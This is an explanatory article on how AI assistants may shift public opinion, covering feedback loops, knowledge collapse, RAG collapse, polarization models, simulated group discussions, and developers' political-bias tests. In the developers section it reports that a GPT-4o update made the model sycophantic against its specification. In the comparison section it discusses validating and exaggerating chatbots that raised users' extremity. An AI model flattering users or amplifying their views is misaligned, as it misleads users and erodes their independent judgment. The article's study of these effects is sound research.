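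Qiu and colleagues analyzed 837,989 real conversations from WildChat to measure how varied users' messages were in the moral, political and religious concepts they mentioned. Over time, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward on all three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. Among the most active users, six measures of variety all pointed to a decline after new versions, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

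A feedback loop could cause a downward turn on those dates, but a new version of the assistant could also change what people write about without having learned anything from its users. The concepts in a message are also weak evidence of the writer's position, since both supporters and opponents of abortion mention it. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why variety dropped.

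### How rare knowledge disappears

An assistant can be right about the typical answer and still narrow what people know. In an example from the economist Andrew Peterson, reported by The Decoder, a chatbot that says monetary policy causes inflation isn't making anything up, but it leaves out other causes. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models a community whose members can either search widely at full cost or use a cheaper AI that returns knowledge nearer the center of the distribution. The public's knowledge consists of the 100 most recent contributions. When AI is 20% cheaper, public beliefs end up 2.3 times further from the truth than without the discount.

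Suppose 5% of good sources mention a rare cause of inflation. The chance that none of 100 contributions mentions it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. If 80% of contributors use an assistant that never mentions it, only 1% of contributions do, and the chance that none of the 100 mentions it rises to 37%. The average belief may hardly change, so a poll could miss the loss. But people in Peterson's model can choose the more expensive search if they think rare knowledge is worth having, so collapse happens only under some conditions.

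In September 2026, a study led by the University of Copenhagen revived the phrase "knowledge collapse". The university's announcement, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), reports that even GPT-5, the most varied of 27 models, gives at least 18.7% less varied information than Google. The original paper, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), is more encouraging because it reports that the variety of claims in the models' answers increased substantially over three years in all but one family of models.

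Wright and colleagues asked about 155 topics in 200 ways each and grouped the resulting 70 million claims by meaning. Their measure is the effective number of different claims, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of claims with meaning i. Four equally common claims score 4, but if one of them makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, the score is only about 1.2. GPT-5 averaged 2,621 and the top 40 Google results 3,110. That makes Google 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, or GPT-5 about 15.7% less varied than Google, a slightly smaller gap than the announcement gives. (The true gap may be larger, because the method understates Google's variety.)

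Few people read 40 pages of search results, so the comparison covers what a whole population could find, not what one person reads. The study also didn't measure what people know. But if a loop were already causing severe collapse, the variety of answers would probably be falling. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, September 2026) found that leading models often reduce a large range of valid answers to a few standard ones. That supports Peterson's assumption about the center, but it doesn't show a decline over time.

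### Loops without retraining

An assistant that searches the web can learn from its own answers as soon as somebody publishes them. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, tested this by having models answer questions from web pages, turning some answers into articles and adding those articles to the pages for the next round. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the answers ended up essentially the same every time. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents.)

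Random losses can produce this kind of convergence. Someone who rolls a die ten times has a 16% chance of never rolling a two. If that happens and the ten rolls set the odds for the next die, that die can never land on two. The models also favored their own writing. After a single self-written article replaced one of the original pages, 23% of questions that compared things such as video games or restaurants had collapsed, up from 3%. Luck partly determined which answers survived. The game *Half-Life* appeared in all ten initial answers about the best video games but later vanished.

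The simulations included no new human writing, and few of the questions were political. Druck and Smith, who work for a marketing company, also made sure the models had access to model-written articles. But they found that a detector classified 42.7% of the pages ChatGPT cited in June 2026 as wholly or partly AI-generated, up from 38.9% in January. Wright and colleagues found that giving models search results made their answers more varied, but they warn that this benefit may depend on people having written the pages.

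### Whether assistants really follow their users

None of this evidence shows that assistants' political positions track those of their users. Companies train models on people's ratings of answers, and raters who prefer answers they agree with pass on their opinions. But developers also influence the models by filtering data and writing instructions. One sentence in Grok's instructions made it lean to one side on abortion, without any change in what its users believed.

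If even 5% of each refresh in the model comes from a curated collection with a constant position, everyone eventually converges on that position, for the same reason that they converge on a fixed source. In a well-mixed population with the fast assistant and a β of 0.2, the remaining distance to that position halves about every 86 rounds. Curation can therefore break the loop, but the public then adopts any error in the collection.

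Anchoring changes the results too. If everyone in the two-group example keeps a weight of 0.5 on their original signal and the training data is proportional, the majority settles at 57 and the minority at 38 with the assistant, compared with 58 and 37 without it. The population's average is 50.6 instead of 50.8. The refresh speed ρ affects only how long beliefs take to settle, because once they do, the assistant's position must equal its training average for any ρ. The theorem about fast updating therefore depends on people giving no weight to their original signals, and experiments suggest that people continue to give them some.

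Slow updating is also an advantage only if the world doesn't change. Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, simulated 1,000 people in a world where the best course of action changes from time to time. People could investigate for themselves, which carried a penalty and could fail, or copy an AI that tracked the population's average. When the AI updated too rarely, people collectively understood the world less well, especially if it changed quickly. On a question such as the effects of a new tax, an assistant that preserves everyone's original opinions may be out of date.

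Even when the AI updated at every step, the population was no better informed than if everyone had investigated alone, because copying took so little effort that too few people gathered new evidence. Steering people away from the AI when it was unreliable didn't help the population either. The population's understanding improved when people checked the AI's answer and investigated for themselves if it was wrong, or when the AI successfully gathered evidence of its own.

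Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, reach a similar concern by looking at incentives. People who study their own problems also add to general knowledge, and a good assistant gives them less reason to study. According to MIT's summary, moderately accurate AI can benefit society, while very accurate AI does net harm. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that knowledge collapses in this model only if AI accuracy passes a threshold and people's effort responds strongly to AI.

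Research on model collapse, the decline of models trained on their own output, offers some reassurance. *The internet is full of AI slop* (Caswell, 2026) reports a study suggesting that tiny amounts of human data may prevent it, and *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that people have oversimplified the threat. But what people write isn't necessarily independent of what models have told them. An essay that someone wrote unaided after an hour with ChatGPT might help prevent a model's prose from declining but still train the model on ChatGPT's opinions.

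### What data would reveal a loop

To detect a feedback loop, researchers need to show that users' opinions change the assistant and that the changed assistant then influences users. If public opinion and a new model's answers both move to the right, both may be responding to the same war or recession. Researchers could ask successive versions of the assistant the same questions and compare the answers with regular opinion surveys. This would show whether the assistant or the public moved first, but not what caused either shift.

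A company could run a much better test by training two copies of a model, one with recent conversations and ratings and one without, and comparing their answers on political questions. If the answers matched, users' influence on the assistant through that data would be negligible. If they differed, the company could randomly assign the copies to users and survey those users some months later, along with people who don't use assistants. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could run randomized experiments too, using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. Those experiments would measure the effect on users, but only the companies can say how much of their training data comes from people who had already consulted the assistant.

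## Assistant behaviours compared on one population

Developers can't choose whom their users talk to, but they can choose how an assistant answers. Each choice changes a part of the earlier formula: the reply slope m, the neutral point ν or the uptake w. To compare the choices, return to the population with half its members at 30 and half at 70, and set the uptake at 0.2. One conversation multiplies the gap between the camps by 1 − w(1 − m) and moves the average by

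w(1 − m)(ν − average).

An assistant that challenges every user, with a slope m of −1 and a neutral point ν of 50, argues each camp's position to the other and moves them to 38 and 62. The gap falls from 40 to 24 and the average stays at 50. But because 1 − m is 2, a lean in the neutral point shifts the average twice as far as it would if the assistant gave everyone the same position. With ν at 60, the average rises to 54 instead of 52.

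The table uses a neutral point of 60 for every behaviour in which the assistant has its own neutral point. It treats balanced arguments as a single message at 50.

| Behaviour | What it changes | Average (from 50) | Gap (from 40) | Shared error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer for all | m = 0 | 52 | 32 | A fifth of the assistant's error reaches everyone | Good for the average, weak for the gap |
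| Balanced arguments | ν near the middle | 50 | 32 | Small if the selection is fair | Weak |
| Mirroring | m = 1 | 50 | 40 | None added, old errors remain | Moderate |
| Exaggerating | m = 1.5 | 49 | 44 | Old errors tend to grow | Mixed |
| Challenging each user | m = −1 | 54 | 24 | Two fifths of the assistant's error reaches everyone | Moderate |
| Asking questions only | w near 0 | 50 | 40 | None added | One large experiment |
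| Different answers from different providers | ν varies between users | 52 | 32 | Smaller if errors are independent | Arithmetic only |
| Relaying other people's views | ν becomes the public's own average | 50 | 32 | None added, old errors remain | Moderate, from group discussions |

In the experiment by Shu and colleagues, GPT-4o's history summaries moved readers 2.5 points relative to Wikipedia. This supports the first row's prediction for the average. The row's prediction for the gap is less well supported, since Hewitt and colleagues found no narrowing between the parties after ordinary chatbot conversations. For balanced arguments, the main evidence is that briefings alone barely changed opinions in earlier Deliberative Polls.

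Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot left the gap about as wide as it was without a conversation, as mirroring would. Rathje and colleagues' validating chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 points, which fits a slope above 1, though the slope of its replies is unknown. Hruschka and Appel's contrary chatbots reduced issue polarization by about 0.28 standard deviations. Li and colleagues' chatbot, which asked questions, improved later discussions without shifting opinion toward either side. Group statements from the Habermas Machine raised agreement by about 8 points, but reading other people's opinions without a statement did not, so an assistant that relays views may need to do more than pass them on to raise agreement.

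### When users resist or pick a side

The challenging assistant loses its advantage if enough users reject the challenge. Suppose a fraction q of each camp moves 8 points away from the position the assistant argues for, instead of toward it. Once q passes 1/4, arguing for 50 to everyone narrows the gap more, provided nobody moves away from 50. At q = 1/3, roughly the share of conservatives who resisted the chatbot that argued for a defense cut, the challenging assistant narrows the gap only to 34.7. If people ignore any reply more than 25 points from their own view, a challenge from 40 points away has no effect, but arguing for 50 still brings the camps to 34 and 66.

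An assistant that challenges everyone also moves the average opinion toward the minority's side. If 60% of people start at 30 and 40% at 70, the average is 46. An assistant with a slope of −1 and a neutral point of 50 raises it to 47.6, because more people move up than down.

The effect of balanced arguments depends on how people read them. If a reply contains a case for 20 and a case for 80, readers who weigh them equally take it as support for 50, while readers who keep only the case for their own side move apart, to 28 and 72. The gap narrows unless people give more than five sixths of the weight to their own side's case. That threshold is fairly high, but a reader who skims for points that support their own view could easily exceed it.

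### Several providers

Suppose each provider's answer is off by about 5 points, provider k has a share sₖ of the users, and the errors of any two providers have a correlation of r. The error averaged over all users is then typically

5 × √(r + (1 − r) Σ sₖ²).

The table multiplies this by an uptake of 0.2 to give the error added to the public's average.

| Correlation between errors | One provider | Four equal providers | Four providers, one with 70% of users |
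|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the added error would not fall below 0.71 points, however many equal providers there were. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 language models in which models agreed on the same wrong answer far more often than chance would predict, and the most accurate models did so most. Better models should make smaller errors, but competition between them may also cancel less of the error that remains.

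One company could also vary its own assistant's answers. If it drew each reply at random from a range centered on 60, the average opinion would still rise to 52, because the random differences cancel out and leave the average reply at 60. This could preserve some variety of argument, but it wouldn't correct a lean.

### What the behaviours cost

Suppose the right answer is 70. The challenging assistant with a neutral point of 50 moves the mistaken camp from 30 to 38, but it also moves the correct camp from 70 to 62, so the typical individual error stays at 20 points. A balanced reply at 50 doesn't reduce the error either. An assistant that told everyone 70 would cut it to 16. Narrowing the gap between camps is therefore a poor goal on factual questions, where one camp may be right.

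Giving everyone the same answer has drawbacks too, even when the answer is accurate. A tenant and a landlord asking about rent control may need different information, whatever their politics. Making an assistant adapt to users' circumstances but not their politics is hard for developers, because each is often a clue to the other. An assistant that asks questions avoids this problem, but it would frustrate someone who just wants to know when the polls close. One that relays public opinion can't correct a mistake that most of the public makes, and one that varies its answers gives some users an answer the developer considers second best.

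Respecting users' autonomy doesn't clearly favour any of these behaviours. Someone who asks for the strongest case against a tax has chosen to hear one side, and an assistant that challenged them anyway would override that choice. But someone who asks a neutral question and gets an answer tailored to their presumed politics hasn't chosen the tailoring and probably doesn't know about it.

### The simulation of 50,000 group discussions

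In October 2026, Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, crossed two of these choices: how agreeable an assistant is and how much it knows about the user. Language models played the people as well as the assistant:

1. Each simulated person had a profile, with details such as religion, and rated a controversial statement on a five-point scale with a short explanation. One statement was that parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children.
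2. The person then saw the answer of another simulated person and, in most conditions, a reply from an assistant instructed to agree, disagree or be neutral. The assistant received no information about the person, their latest answer or their profile.
3. The person answered again, with the last four responses they had seen in memory. Discussions lasted seven rounds.

Some groups had four very similar people. Others had seven, including at least one who was very different from the person at the center. With 50 statements, the design implies 50,000 discussions for each of the three models (versions of Gemma, Qwen and Ministral).

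Grisold and Schneider measured influence as the absolute difference between the average final rating with an assistant and the average without one. The table converts some of their results to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Assistant | Mixed groups | Similar groups |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no information | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Disagreeing, no information | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Disagreeing, given the latest answer | 2.5 | |
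| Disagreeing, given the profile | 5.3 | |

A profile also made agreeing assistants more influential, though less than disagreeing ones. For neutral assistants it made no significant difference.

The measure leaves out most of what matters for polarization. Grisold and Schneider acknowledge that it doesn't show the direction of change, and it can also miss changes in spread. Suppose two equal camps start at 30 and 70, and the neutral point is 50. Whether an assistant exaggerates people's views, challenges them or gives everyone one answer, the average stays at 50, so all three behaviours would score zero.

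Chance alone also produces a positive score, because the score is an absolute difference. Averages from groups of four are probably noisier than averages from groups of seven, which could account for part of the neutral assistant's larger effect in similar groups. Grisold and Schneider instead suggest that the neutral assistant interrupted an echo chamber. They add that regulators might require an instruction such as "be neutral" to counteract extremist views, but warn that this could reduce diversity. It would be worth testing with people whether the neutral assistant makes opinions more moderate before requiring such an instruction.

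There is some reason to doubt the result on profiles. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, information about the user added only 0.4 points to a chatbot's persuasive effect on people. Here the profile added 2.2 to the disagreeing assistant's influence. The two measures differ, but a simulated person consists of little more than a profile, so an assistant given the profile has nearly all the information there is about that person.

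### How far to trust simulated people

A language model that plays a person tends to bring its own default opinion along. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, had pairs of simulated people discuss 12 questions, from abortion to whether pizza is better than sushi. They modelled each change of opinion mainly as the sum of a pull toward the partner's opinion and a pull toward the model's default stance on the topic:

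change = α(xⱼ − xᵢ) + β(b − xᵢ).

Here b is the default stance, and both pulls weaken as the discussion goes on. In most of the six models tested, the pull toward b was stronger, and opinions usually converged after one round. The models also showed smaller biases toward agreeing with any statement and toward what the first speaker said.

The second term has the same form as an assistant's pull toward its neutral point. A simulation of people consulting an assistant may therefore include this kind of pull twice, once from the assistant and once within the simulated people.

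Fadel and colleagues measured how much opinion changes when simulated people talk to nobody. They gave 25 simulated people different roles and starting opinions and had them write about a contested topic for ten rounds, either in a group or seeing only their own earlier text. The variance in opinion still fell by 44% on average among the isolated ones, so discussion does not explain all of the variance lost in groups. Groups ended with less variance than the isolated people in 98 of 108 comparisons, and in 53 runs everyone who held a position ended up on the same side.

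Simulated people can also agree on something false. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models changed their stated belief in a claim after hearing another view, across 73,080 exchanges, and used the responses to simulate populations of 10,000. With four of the eight models, the populations became confident of false claims, and the pattern of connections between members had almost no effect. Small drifts in each exchange accumulated. A drift of 0.2 points per round, for instance, would take average belief from 50 to 100 in 250 rounds. By contrast, in the experiment by Becker and colleagues, real people in equal networks became more accurate, and the network made a large difference.

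Dhayalkar used models with at most nine billion parameters, as did Fadel and colleagues. These are far smaller than the leading assistants. Brockers and colleagues found that the more capable models in their study changed their opinions less, and pairs played by Grok hardly converged. Newer models may therefore have biases of a different size, though they probably still have a default stance.

Grisold and Schneider's design partly addresses the problem, because drift that occurs both with and without the assistant should largely cancel in the comparison. Their three models gave similar results for which kinds of assistant had more influence (correlations of 0.65 to 0.96), but much less similar results for which statements the assistant affected most (0.30 to 0.38). Such simulations look more useful for choosing what to test on people than for predicting how an assistant will affect opinion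 on a particular issue.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, rules out using them to manipulate people or erode participation in civic processes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes objectivity as a default that only an explicit instruction can override and that shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes". A user who merely sounds conservative should therefore get the same substance as anyone else (a slope of 0), while a user who asks for the conservative case can have it. OpenAI also promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through ChatGPT's system messages, which are the company's own instructions to the model.

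Some of OpenAI's rules concern the whole population. Kowatek's *OpenAI pledges that its models won’t censor viewpoints* quotes a rule against avoiding topics in ways that, "if repeated at scale, may shut out some viewpoints from public life". OpenAI also kept its limits on tailoring political content to individuals, although many participants in a survey it ran wanted them relaxed. LLMBase reports that the company was worried about such targeting on a large scale.

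Anthropic trains its Claude models on a "constitution" of behavioural principles. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude's standing instructions are to avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric, use neutral terms, and pass an "Ideological Turing Test" by describing opposing views in a way that the people who hold them would accept as their own. Anthropic has also trained Claude not to push users to "challenge their perspectives", presumably to respect their autonomy. Pushing users in this way is the behaviour with the largest predicted effect on the gap.

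An AI assistant may not behave as its developer says it should. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's specification. OpenAI attributed this to weighting feedback signals wrongly in training.

### What the developers' tests measure

For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for faults such as one-sided coverage, presenting opinions as the assistant's own and amplifying the user's slant. GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral questions produced little bias and charged ones produced more, especially charged liberal ones, so the reply slope may differ between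 the liberal and conservative sides of the scale.

Anthropic's test uses paired requests. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and then that the Act weakens it. The model does well if both answers are equally detailed and engaged. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports scores for models that all now have successors: 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

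An assistant can score perfectly on this test while the gap between camps widens. Suppose each camp asks for the case for its own side, and the assistant writes equally good cases for positions 10 and 90. The camps move from 30 and 70 to 26 and 74, so the gap grows from 40 to 48. The test wasn't designed to detect this. Even-handed responses to requests also don't show where a model's neutral point lies when nobody requests a side. Grok 4 scored 96%, yet several audits placed versions of Grok to the right of other chatbots.

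OpenAI's test comes closer to measuring the slope, because it varies the politics of the question. But a bias score isn't a position on the opinion scale, so it can't show how far users would move. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show any sign of political bias. Most replies aren't about politics, so the rate among political replies must be higher. If each of 1.2 billion weekly users received ten replies, 0.01% would still be 1.2 million replies a week.

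The larger concern for public opinion is a lean too slight for a grader to flag in any one reply. If every political answer leaned 2 points too far to one side, each could pass as fair, but at an uptake of 0.2, one conversation would shift the average user by 0.4 points. Scoring replies one at a time also can't reveal whether a million fair answers all used the same four arguments, or what users said to each other afterward.

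Anthropic released its method for others to use. Outside researchers could adapt it by replacing the paired requests with questions that people of different politics really ask, placing every reply on the same scale as its user's opinion, and weighting the results by how often people ask each question. This would give a slope and a neutral point for each issue, but the researchers would still need to survey the users to find out whether anyone's opinion changed.
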